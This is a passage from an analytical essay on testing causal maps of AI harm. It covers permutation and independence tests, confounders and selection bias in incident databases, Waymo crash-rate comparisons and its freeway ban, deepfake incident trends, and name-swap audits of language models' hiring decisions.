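This diagram has four nodes, like the chain that the test cannot refute, but reversing its labels changes the independences because the two arrows then meet at a different node. Only one of the 24 labellings gives the same independences, so p_TPa is 4.2% and the test can only just refute the diagram.

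An ordinary independence test can still reject the short chain by comparing injuries with the safeguard on and off among users who received the same harmful answer. The permutation test fails here only because a random guess has a one in three chance of being as good as the expert's map.

Neither test can refute a map that has an arrow between every pair of variables. For example, if arrows run from the safeguard to the answer, from the answer to the injury and from the safeguard directly to the injury, the map implies no independences, and every relabelling of it is equivalent. The tests can't refute Chin's flowcharts of catastrophic risks either, because Chin does not treat a missing arrow as a claim.

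Passing also doesn't show that a map is the right one, because every equivalent map passes too. If the original chain passes, so does the reversed chain, in which injuries lead to harmful answers, and so does a map in which the harmful answer causes both the injury and the removal of the safeguard. The dates of events can rule out these alternatives, which tests of independence cannot do.

The test can falsify one map and not another when both contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose the five-node chain above is correct and there are enough data to detect every real association without false alarms. If an expert swaps the last two steps, so that the lawsuit comes before the injury, three of the six independences the expert's map implies are false. Of the 120 labellings, 36 do at least as well, so p_LMC is 30% and the map is falsified. If an expert instead swaps the first two steps, so that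 the harmful answer leads to the removal of the safeguard, only one implied independence is false. Four labellings do at least as well, so p_LMC is 3.3% and the map is not falsified. The results differ because the map implies three independences for the misplaced last node, but few or none for the nodes at the start of the chain.

### Proteins, cars and cloud services

Eulig and colleagues ran the test on three real systems for which other researchers or engineers had a map they broadly trusted.

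| Data | Size of map | Observations | Independences violated | p_LMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signals in human immune cells | 11 nodes, 19 arrows | 853 cells | 8% | 0.031 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 nodes, 9 arrows | 398 models | 50% | 0.00 |
| Response times of cloud services | 39 nodes, 40 arrows | 432 periods of 20 minutes | 22% | 0.00 |

None of the three maps is falsified at the 5% level. The car map best shows why the raw count of violations is misleading, because half of its implied independences failed, yet almost no shuffled version had as few violations. The protein map had by far the fewest violations but the weakest result, and it would have been falsified at a 1% threshold.

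For the cloud application, the researchers started from a diagram of which service calls which and reversed the arrows to show cause and effect. If the checkout page calls the payment service, a slow payment service makes the page slow, so the causal arrow runs from the payment service to the page. Engineers can get such a call diagram from the software, but no one has an equivalent for a pathway that runs through a user's decisions.

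To test how much an expert has to know, Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who knew all the arrows among some of the nodes and guessed the rest. On the three real datasets, the maps were falsified on average when the expert knew 80% of the nodes or fewer. An expert who knows 80% of the nodes knows only about 64% of the pairs. The researchers accept that beating random labels may seem an easy test, but note that many simulated experts failed it. Two of the three algorithms they used to infer a map from the protein data also failed.

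A map can do much better than random and still be wrong. Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies*, tested a 16-arrow version of the protein map on the same 853 cells. The map implies 76,580 independences, but these all follow from a list of ten, so ten tests were enough. Three failed, two of them with p-values of 0.002 or less, which is hard to explain as false alarms. Jeong and colleagues concluded that the map may need revising before anyone uses it as a benchmark. This is consistent with the result of Eulig and colleagues, because a map that is right about most of the proteins will beat nearly all random labellings and still fail a few direct tests.

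The reversed call diagram has run into the same trouble. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, test whether a map is the true one, using as little as a single abnormal event. They rely on the principle that a weak anomaly rarely causes a strong one. Suppose a map has an arrow from service A to service B. During an outage, A is slow to a degree seen one time in ten, while B is slow to a degree seen one time in 10,000. If A were B's only parent and B were otherwise working normally, a jump that large would typically have a probability of at most

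(1/10,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/1,000.

Either something else went wrong at B, or the arrow is in the wrong place. So the test requires knowing where the fault began, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have begun.

Orchard and colleagues applied this to 18 anomalies in a cloud application. In the permutation test, the reversed call diagram did better than random in every traffic scenario. Their own test rejected the diagram more often than false alarms would explain, and in heavy traffic it rejected it for almost every anomaly. They checked the method on light measurements from a laboratory device whose causal structure is well understood, and it rejected that map no more often than it should. The call diagram seems to be roughly right but to leave out something important in heavy traffic.

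For AI harm, this suggests using the permutation test as a first screen. If an expert's map failed it on plenty of data, that would be strong evidence against the map. Passing would justify testing directly each independence the map implies, which also shows where the map is wrong.

### When the drawn arrows are right and a cause is missing

A map can fail these tests even if every arrow on it is correct. Suppose an expert draws

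safeguard removed → harmful answer → hospital admission

and a company switches the safeguard off at random for half of 200,000 users. In each half, 10,000 people are seriously ill, which the company doesn't record. With the safeguard off, the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 10% of all users. With it on, only 1% of healthy users get one, but the figure for ill users is still 10%, because their desperate and repeated questions wear the safeguard down. A harmful answer doubles everyone's risk of going to hospital, to 20% for the ill and 1% for the healthy.

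| | Harmful answers to ill users | Harmful answers to healthy users | Admissions after a harmful answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard off | 1,000 | 9,000 | 200 + 90 = 290 | 2.9% |
| Safeguard on | 1,000 | 900 | 200 + 9 = 209 | 11.0% |

The map implies that the two rates should be equal. Users with the safeguard on went to hospital almost four times as often, so the test would strongly reject the map. But removing the safeguard does cause harmful answers, and harmful answers do lead to hospital admissions. Across all 200,000 users, the safeguard prevents about 40 admissions.

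The problem arises because the map omits a confounder, illness. The harmful answer is a collider, a node where two arrows meet, here one from the safeguard and one from illness. The safeguard and illness are unrelated among users in general. But a user who got a harmful answer despite the safeguard was probably ill, so the two are correlated if we look only at harmful answers.

An expert who suspects a common cause but has no data on it can draw a two-headed arrow:

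harmful answer ↔ hospital admission

This means that something unrecorded affects both. The corrected map no longer implies that the safeguard and admission are independent given the answer, so the data above do not count against it. Unfortunately, nothing else does either, because that was the only independence the map implied.

Longer maps keep some of their independences. In the five-node chain, adding a two-headed arrow between the harmful answer and the injury removes two of the six independences, those between the injury and the two earliest nodes. The other four still hold, including all three that involve the lawsuit.

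When some nodes in a large map are unrecorded, it is difficult to find the independences that can still be tested. Jeong and colleagues give an example with ten nodes, in which 11 tests are enough if all ten are recorded. When three of the nodes are hidden, none of the 11 tests can be run as it stands, because each mentions a hidden node. Two can be run once the hidden nodes are removed from them, but those two would also pass in a system with a completely different structure. The map still implies 753 independences among the seven recorded nodes, and Jeong and colleagues' algorithm finds five tests that cover them all.

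If an expert draws a two-headed arrow between every pair of nodes, no test of independences can reject the map. It would be reasonable to ask the expert to name a suspected common cause, such as illness, for each of these arrows.

### Maps that experts leave partly blank

Experts often know some arrows and not others. Suppose one is sure of the chain

safeguard removed → harmful answer → advice followed → injury

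but does not know whether a harmful answer can also injure users directly, for instance by distressing someone who never follows the advice. This is a partially specified map, and there are two ways to complete it. The way to test it is to work out which independences both completions imply.

| Independence | Without the direct arrow | With the direct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed and safeguard, given the answer | Implied | Implied |
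| Injury and safeguard, given the answer | Implied | Implied |
| Injury and answer, given advice followed | Implied | Not implied |

If the data reject either independence in the top two rows, both completions are wrong, and so is something the expert was sure of. If they reject only the independence in the bottom row, the expert was right about everything they committed to, and the data have supplied the missing arrow. The comparison has to include every independence that each completion implies, not just the short lists based on parents. The independence between injury and safeguard given the answer follows from both lists but appears on neither.

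The permutation test could be adapted in the same way, by counting only violations of the shared independences and shuffling the labels of the partial map. Leaving more of the map blank makes it less likely to be wrong but reduces the number of shared independences, so p_TPa would tend to rise.

Listing the completions by hand soon becomes impractical. Each uncertain pair of nodes can have an arrow in either direction or no arrow, so ten such pairs give 59,049 combinations, excluding any that contain cycles. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) calls such a listing generally infeasible, and instead searches a single graph that combines the structures found in any of the completions.

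Experts can often say that two things influence each other over time but have to leave the delay blank because they don't know it. For example, AI incidents lead to new rules, which then change the number of incidents. Ferreira and Assaad (2024), in *Identifying Macro Conditional Independencies and Macro Total Effects in Summary Causal Graphs*, study maps in which each node stands for a whole series of measurements and the timing is left out. They allow hidden confounders and loops like the one between rules and incidents. They prove that an independence can be read off such a map if and only if it holds in every detailed map that fits it. A tester can therefore find exactly the independencies that all the detailed maps share without listing those maps. The proof applies only to whole series, so it would not cover a claim about incidents in March and rules in June.

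A single node can also cover different kinds of events. "Harmful answer", for example, includes both a wrong dose and an insult. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when nodes group several variables together, the arrows between them do not determine which independences hold. Removing a safeguard might affect only the insults, while only the wrong doses cause injuries. The map would then show a path from safeguard to injury that no case could follow. Coarse labels can also make a correct map fail a statistical test. If removing the safeguard makes harmful answers more dangerous as well as more frequent, a database that records only whether an answer was harmful will show more injuries among harmful answers when the safeguard is off.

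Some experts never draw a map at all, and only say of each pair of factors which one affects the other and how strongly. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, cite evidence that people find this easier. Their method checks whether the answers fit together, and it allows for hidden confounders. Suppose A, B and C are measured on a common scale and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. An expert says that A affects B, A affects C and B affects C, each with a strength of 0.5, so that each effect accounts for the whole correlation. Each statement is fine alone. Together they are not, because A now pushes B and C in the same direction:

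1. Of A's total effect on C, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 runs through B, which leaves a direct effect of 0.25.
2. As a common cause of B and C, A therefore adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to their correlation.
3. B's own effect on C adds 0.5, for a total of 0.625. The observed figure is 0.5.

The statements can all be true only if some hidden confounder happens to subtract exactly 0.125, which Jahn and Janzing consider implausible. They argue that a full model should not need more hidden confounding than the separate pairs do, since it includes common causes that the pairs leave out. A negative score on their measure therefore counts against the expert, while a positive score is inconclusive. Their argument is about typical cases, so a set of true statements could still score negative by coincidence. When they tried the method on language models' statements about socioeconomic indicators, generally better models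 tended to score higher.

An unreliable expert can also help choose the tests. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) uses experts' guesses to order the independence tests, but the outcome of each test depends only on the data. A bad guess therefore wastes time but doesn't corrupt the result.

### Testing on harmful cases only

All of these tests assume that the data include ordinary use. Incident databases leave it out, which can make unrelated causes look linked, and very few records are enough to make the false link convincing.

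Suppose a safeguard fails in 10% of uses and the user is malicious in 10%, independently of each other. Either is enough to cause harm. In 10,000 uses, there would be:

| | Malicious user | No malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failed | 100, all harmful | 900, all harmful |
| Safeguard held | 900, all harmful | 8,100, none harmful |

Across all uses, 10% of users are malicious whether or not the safeguard failed. The database contains only the 1,900 harmful cases. Malicious users are involved in 100 of the 1,000 cases where the safeguard failed, which is still 10%, but in all 900 cases where it held.

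The correct map has no arrow between the two causes, so it implies that they are independent, and a test on the database rejects this. Nineteen records in the same proportions would be enough for this, with a p-value of about 0.0001. A map with a false arrow between safeguard and user would pass. The same collider effect caused the error in the hospital example, but here the collider is held constant because the database leaves out harmless uses, rather than by anyone's choice. The arrows into the harm cannot be tested, because harm is present in every record and cannot vary with anything.

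Some independences do survive. Suppose a faulty software update is one reason why safeguards fail:

faulty update → safeguard failed → harm ← malicious user

Among harmful cases with a failed safeguard, 10% of users are malicious whether or not an update caused the failure. A researcher could test this independence using the database alone. The independence would disappear only if reporting depended on both factors, for example if journalists were especially likely to cover malicious users exploiting a faulty update.

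The newer methods offer limited help. Orchard and colleagues warn that their test is invalid if someone tests the map on an event they picked because it was abnormal, and nearly every entry in an incident database was picked that way. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) finds that certain patterns in covariance tables still carry information about both the causes and the selection, even when there are hidden variables. Those patterns come from continuous measurements, but incident databases mostly hold categories.

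A company with usage logs can fix this more simply by adding some harmless cases. In the example, it could sample one in every hundred of the 8,100 harmless uses and count each of the 81 as a hundred. Malicious users would again account for 900 of the 9,000 uses where the safeguard held, or 10%, and the false link would disappear.

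## Driverless car crashes and deepfake fraud

Driverless cars are among the few AI systems with public records of ordinary use as well as harm. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. Researchers can use these reports to check a database built from news stories and to calculate crashes per mile. No authority counts incidents involving deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio of real people, or measures how much people use the tools that make them.

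*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same analysis to driverless car crashes and deepfake fraud. The car results can be checked against official reports, and how well they hold up is the best guide to how far to trust the deepfake results.

### Why a count can rise while danger falls

Three things determine how many crashes a database contains:

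recorded crashes = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes recorded

Consider some invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Crashes | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Share recorded | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Recorded crashes | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Recorded crashes per million miles | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

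In Year 2 the cars are half as dangerous as in Year 1, but the number of recorded crashes doubles because they drive four times as far. In Year 3 nothing changes on the road, but the number rises by 50% because journalists have become more interested. Dividing by mileage corrects for the extra driving, but it makes Year 3 look 50% more dangerous than Year 2. Correcting for the change in journalists' interest requires a record that includes nearly every crash, or a good estimate of the share it includes.

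Crash counts can rise with mileage even when the crash rate is steady. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had counted 57 rear-end crashes with injuries by the end of 2025 and 88 by June 2026. Over those six months its total driverless mileage grew from about 171 million to 271 million, so the rate stayed at about one such crash per three million miles.

### News stories against mandatory reports

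Abraham and colleagues compared 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, month by month, with the collisions that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, belongs to the organisation that runs the database, so the team had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the department received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because news coverage takes time, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The correlation was highest at a lag of two months, when it reached 0.199. At that lag, one series accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Neither correlation is statistically significant.

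They also sorted each month of both series into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", according to the level and trend of incidents. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The resulting kappa is 0.062, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. Part of the problem is that the database had no incidents in 46 months, a phase that never occurs in the official series. In the remaining 39 months the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

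Abraham and colleagues report 85 months, but the study period they give, January 2019 to February 2025, is only 74 months long. Their percentages only work with 85. They report 15.3% agreement, which is 13 matches out of 85, and no whole number out of 74 gives that figure. They also number October 2023 as month 57, which fits a count starting from zero in January 2019, so 85 months would run to January 2026. But the car incidents stop in February 2025, so they may have counted 11 months with no data as months without incidents. Dropping those months would raise agreement to 13 out of 74, or 17.6%, and kappa to about 0.07, but would not change the conclusion.

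An algorithm that detects lasting shifts in a series found five in the official reports and three in the database. Two of the database's shifts, in February 2021 and November 2024, matched official ones. This may overstate how well the database tracks the official reports, because all the dates fall on a five-month grid, which leaves only about 16 possible dates in 85 months. Three shifts placed on that grid at random would match at least two of the official ones about one time in five.

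Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, suspended its driverless cars in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but the average level of incidents in the database rose in the six months after the suspension because the media covered the story so heavily. Someone using the database to test the arrow from suspending a fleet to fewer crashes would have got the wrong sign. Abraham and colleagues tested for changes around 17 events, including this suspension, fatal crashes and new regulations. None of the changes was statistically significant, and only six went in the direction they had expected.

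Part of the mismatch comes from the database's scope rather than the media's choices. The database covers incidents anywhere, and its 75 include cases involving Tesla's driver assistance, which a human has to supervise. One is a May 2021 allegation that Tesla had misrepresented that system, rather than a crash. A cleaner test would check which of California's 793 collision reports reached the news. That would directly measure the share recorded and show how it varies with the severity of the crash and the company involved.

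Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 a month, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274). The incidents also came from several places, while the miles came only from California. The researchers say the falling rate suggests that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than growing danger. That may be true, but these data can't show that the cars became safer.

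They argue that experts can still learn from the database by reading individual reports. When they tried this for California, they identified Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and so that incidents mostly follow mileage. This assumption is reasonable for dating deployments, but using it to test whether danger per mile has changed would be circular.

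### Do driverless cars injure fewer people?

Because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, researchers can test a more useful arrow:

automated driving → fewer injuries

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had about 183 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common, with about three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's counts include crashes that other drivers caused. It does not report deaths separately because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

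Differences in where and when Waymo's cars and human drivers drive could explain some of the gap, because trips were not randomly assigned between them. Differences in how crashes are reported could also contribute.

| Difference | How Waymo handles it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Uses only surface streets for both | No result for freeways |
| Place | Uses local crash data, weighted by where its cars drive | Differences between nearby streets |
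| Time of day | Makes no adjustment | Crash rates are higher late at night |
| Reporting | Raises the human injury rate, since police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes | The national estimate may not fit each city |

Adjusting for where cars drive can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average rate is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8, which reflects the same mix of driving. If the fleet's rate were four, it would look worse than human drivers before the adjustment and better after it.

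Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The comparison therefore understates its taxis' advantage if they do more of their driving late at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do less.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less common with Waymo, which makes no correction for unreported crashes in that comparison.

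Waymo's cars are newer than average, which is another possible confounder, but this seems to explain little. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models. Waymo's taxis also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but this can't explain why airbags deploy less often. The remaining confounders could account for the whole gap in injuries only if they made Waymo's driving conditions more than five times as safe as those of the human drivers in the comparison, which is hard to believe.

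### An independent check

Waymo wrote the crash reports and did the analysis, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, describes one in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crash reports that companies sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024, then removed duplicates and events such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. This left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police.

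Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The researchers had to decide which crashes were serious enough to count, but if twice as many of Waymo's crashes had qualified, its rate would still have been 37% lower than that of human drivers.

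The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The 35% and 90% figures can both be correct, because the size of the benefit depends on which years and kinds of crash are compared.

*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS results, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. People often worry that cautious driverless cars brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind. These results count against a map in which automation makes rear-end collisions more common overall, but unexpected braking could still cause some of them. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of all Waymo's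 crashes with injuries.

IIHS was more critical of the federal reporting system. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox vehicles, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. The evidence for the arrow from automated driving to fewer injuries therefore comes from one company. There may also be a selection effect, since a company with a poor safety record would have less reason to publish its mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also points out that crash databases for human drivers use different injury scales.

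### Freeway construction zones

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. It had already halted them in California once that year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

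The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so none of this appears in it. Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have calculated separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, which prepares for a comparison on freeways. But a freeway crash rate might not have revealed the problem either, because it leaves out near misses, such as driving past the cones into a work zone when nobody is standing there. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

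Even if such incidents did cause crashes, an average could hide them. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles everywhere. A driverless car has 0.7 on ordinary roads but 40 in construction zones, where it does 0.5% of its driving. Its overall rate is

0.995 × 0.7 + 0.005 × 40 ≈ 0.9.

That is 78% lower than the human rate, although the car is ten times as dangerous as a human driver in construction zones. Waymo's cars could prevent many injuries overall and still have a fault serious enough to justify keeping them off freeways. To reflect this, an expert's map needs a separate node for construction zones. Testing how dangerous these zones are for the cars would require knowing how many miles the cars drove through them and how often human drivers make the same mistake.

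### Dating the rise in deepfakes

In 2026 Atherton wrote on the AI Incident Database's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian reported that a study had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. They saw this as a sign that such statements are in high demand and that researchers should make them carefully.

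Their own analysis covers 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. It counts them all equally, so an early academic demonstration has the same weight as a fraud that costs millions, and the result is not a measure of fraud alone. The number of incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After adjusting for the popularity of deepfake software and for media attention, the researchers dated the lasting rise earlier, to March 2022. They wrote that it coincided with the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. On a causal map, this suggests:

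face-swapping tools released → more deepfake incidents

Roop and FaceFusion appeared 14 and 17 months after the rise they supposedly explain. Ecosyste.ms' *Roop*, an entry in an index of open source software, dates Roop's repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to 28 May 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *FaceFusion* gives 17 August 2023 for the other tool. Elsewhere, the study describes Roop as the tool that set off the "2023 viral explosion".

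The claim still fails if the rise is dated differently. As with the cars, the algorithm chose break dates from a five-month grid. When Abraham and colleagues varied how quickly they discounted older software, the main break moved to September 2021 or February 2022. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the only period of clearly raised risk began in January 2023, still four months before Roop. That version has only 0.7 incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022, so the supposed change in March 2022 rests on very few cases.

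### What the adjustment removes

With no equivalent of miles driven, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the stars that users had given eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects on GitHub. A star is a kind of bookmark. They gave it half as much weight after 24 months, to allow for tools going out of date. Their model is

log(expected incidents) = constant + a × time + b × time² + c × Google searches + log(software popularity).

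They then looked for lasting shifts in the gap between recorded and expected incidents.

Stars are a weak measure of use, because people can star a project they never run, and a criminal can make many videos with a project without starring it. The researchers also chose the eight projects from those most popular in December 2025, so the measure may miss tools that people used in 2020 and later abandoned.

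A more serious problem is that the eight projects include Roop and FaceFusion. If a new tool doubles both the popularity measure and the number of incidents, the model predicts twice as many incidents, and the gap between predicted and actual incidents stays at zero. Adjusting for popularity therefore removes the effect that the researchers wanted to attribute to the tools. Popularity is a mediator here, because a tool's release causes harm through people using it. Adjusting for Google searches can have a similar effect, since a shocking deepfake makes people search for the word.

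The time trend removes still more. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, the most in any period, compared with 0.2 a month before July 2020. But the adjusted risk was almost the same in both periods, at 0.05 standard deviations above the average and 0.05 below it. Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents per unit of tool availability had returned to their earlier level. However, they scaled software popularity from 10 to 100, so it can account for at most a tenfold rise, and incidents rose 66-fold. Relative to that index, incidents were at least 6.6 times as common in 2025 as before July 2020. In the model, the passage of time and media attention account for the rest.

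Reporting may have changed as well. The researchers acknowledge that contributors probably looked harder for deepfakes once generative AI was in the news, and that early cases on underground forums rarely made it into the press. They argue that the rise is still robust because a shift from low to high risk appears under many different model settings. But changing a model's settings cannot correct for incidents missing from the data. Their main conclusions about cars were also stable across settings, yet the database did not match the official record.

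Roop could still have contributed to the surge later in 2023. A fairly simple test is to compare face-swap incidents with voice-cloning incidents, since Roop swaps faces but doesn't clone voices. If Roop contributed, face-swap incidents should have risen more than voice-cloning incidents after May 2023. The comparison would remove much of the reporting bias, because media interest in deepfakes would affect both kinds. New voice-cloning software released at the same time could still distort the result, so a researcher would have to check for it.

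### Testing deepfake policies before and after

Abraham and colleagues also examined 22 attempts to reduce deepfake harm, including laws, platform rules and international declarations. They compared adjusted risk in the three months before and after each one. Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002, corrected for the number of tests). It did not change significantly after the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on AI safety, or after the EU's AI Act came into force in 2024. The researchers conclude that rules work when they reach a point of control, such as a platform, and fail when they cannot reach anonymous users.

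This is a plausible theory, but the evidence for it is thin. At the rates recorded in 2020, the six months around TikTok's change would contain one or two deepfake incidents on average across all platforms, so one case more or less could change the result. The same method also shows risk rising by 1.77 standard deviations (p = 0.006) when Facebook launched a contest to build deepfake detectors in December 2019. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have encouraged people to find new ways of making deepfakes. Attributing the fall to TikTok's rules would also mean attributing the rise to Facebook's contest, and it seems more likely that both changes are noise.

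A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the policy's effect from the effects of other events in those months. A better test would compare deepfakes on TikTok with those on platforms that kept their rules the same. It would need the platforms' counts of deepfakes, including those they removed before anyone reported them, and of all videos uploaded.

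## Audits of hiring software

Nobody can rerun 2020 without TikTok's new rules, but anyone with access to a hiring program can give it the same application twice and change only the name. The usual map of how such programs discriminate is:

biased past decisions → training data → scores → people hired

If an employer has favoured men for years, software trained on its records will tend to score men higher, and recruiters who follow the scores will keep hiring men. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites the best-known case, an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

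Changing the name tests a single arrow, which the usual map takes for granted:

applicant's apparent group → score

### Sending the same application twice

In a paired audit, two applications are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name. Because the auditor chooses the names, there is no confounder to adjust for.

Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which fictitious applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment at 108 large US companies found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points among applicants to the same employer.

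Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, they wrote four pairs of profiles. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. That gave 24,024 pairs per model, and only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the result. With GPT-3.5-turbo there were 1,396 of these. The White candidate alone got a yes in 953 and the Black candidate alone in 443, so the gap is

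(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. The split is far more uneven than chance would produce, even though the model treated both candidates alike in 94% of pairs.

### Newer models lean the other way

GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, was the only one of the 14 models to favour White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Seven of the nine gaps remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

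Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. Only one of their models dates from 2023, so their evidence that models differ is stronger than their evidence of a trend. Size may matter as well as age. A small Llama model from July 2024 had the largest gap in favour of Black names, and a larger one released that November had none. Whatever the cause, an employer can't rely on an audit if the vendor has since switched models.

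In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. They gave each of 29 models 70,800 choices between two candidates, across 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status outright. The two candidates also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects of qualifications from those of gender, race and disability.

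Twenty of the models had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. These models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In a choice between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, a 13% difference means choosing the woman about 53 times in 100.

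Wang and colleagues also tested an earlier part of the map by comparing ten models with versions of themselves from before post-training. They report that post-training raised the advantage for women from under 3% to over 13%, a 396% increase from a low starting point. The penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to 8%. In the one model family with open training data, safety examples that advocated equality for disabled people were 40% rarer than examples that advocated racial equality. The researchers think this helps explain the difference, which is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a comparison of three groups in one dataset.

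These results only partly fit the usual map, which predicts that models trained on large amounts of human writing will favour the groups that employers have favoured. Wang and colleagues compared the models with a review of 169 experiments on employers, who responded positively to Black applicants 32% less often than to White ones, to disabled applicants 41% less often than to others, and to women 4% more often than to men. The models lean the same way as employers on gender and disability, but the opposite way on race, even before post-training. However, the models barely responded to qualifications at that stage either, and post-training also increased the weight they gave to qualifications, by 235–352%. A model that chooses almost at random can't show much bias, so the small early effects are weak evidence that the training text was unbiased. The map may still be right about software trained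 on one employer's hiring records, which neither study tested.

Audits of salary estimates show the opposite pattern. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3%. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both patterns in one experiment, in which the models were more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man but recommended paying her less. So the studies need not contradict each other. A map of this harm needs separate nodes for interviews and pay, because the same signal can raise a candidate's chance of an interview and lower their pay.

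### What New York City requires

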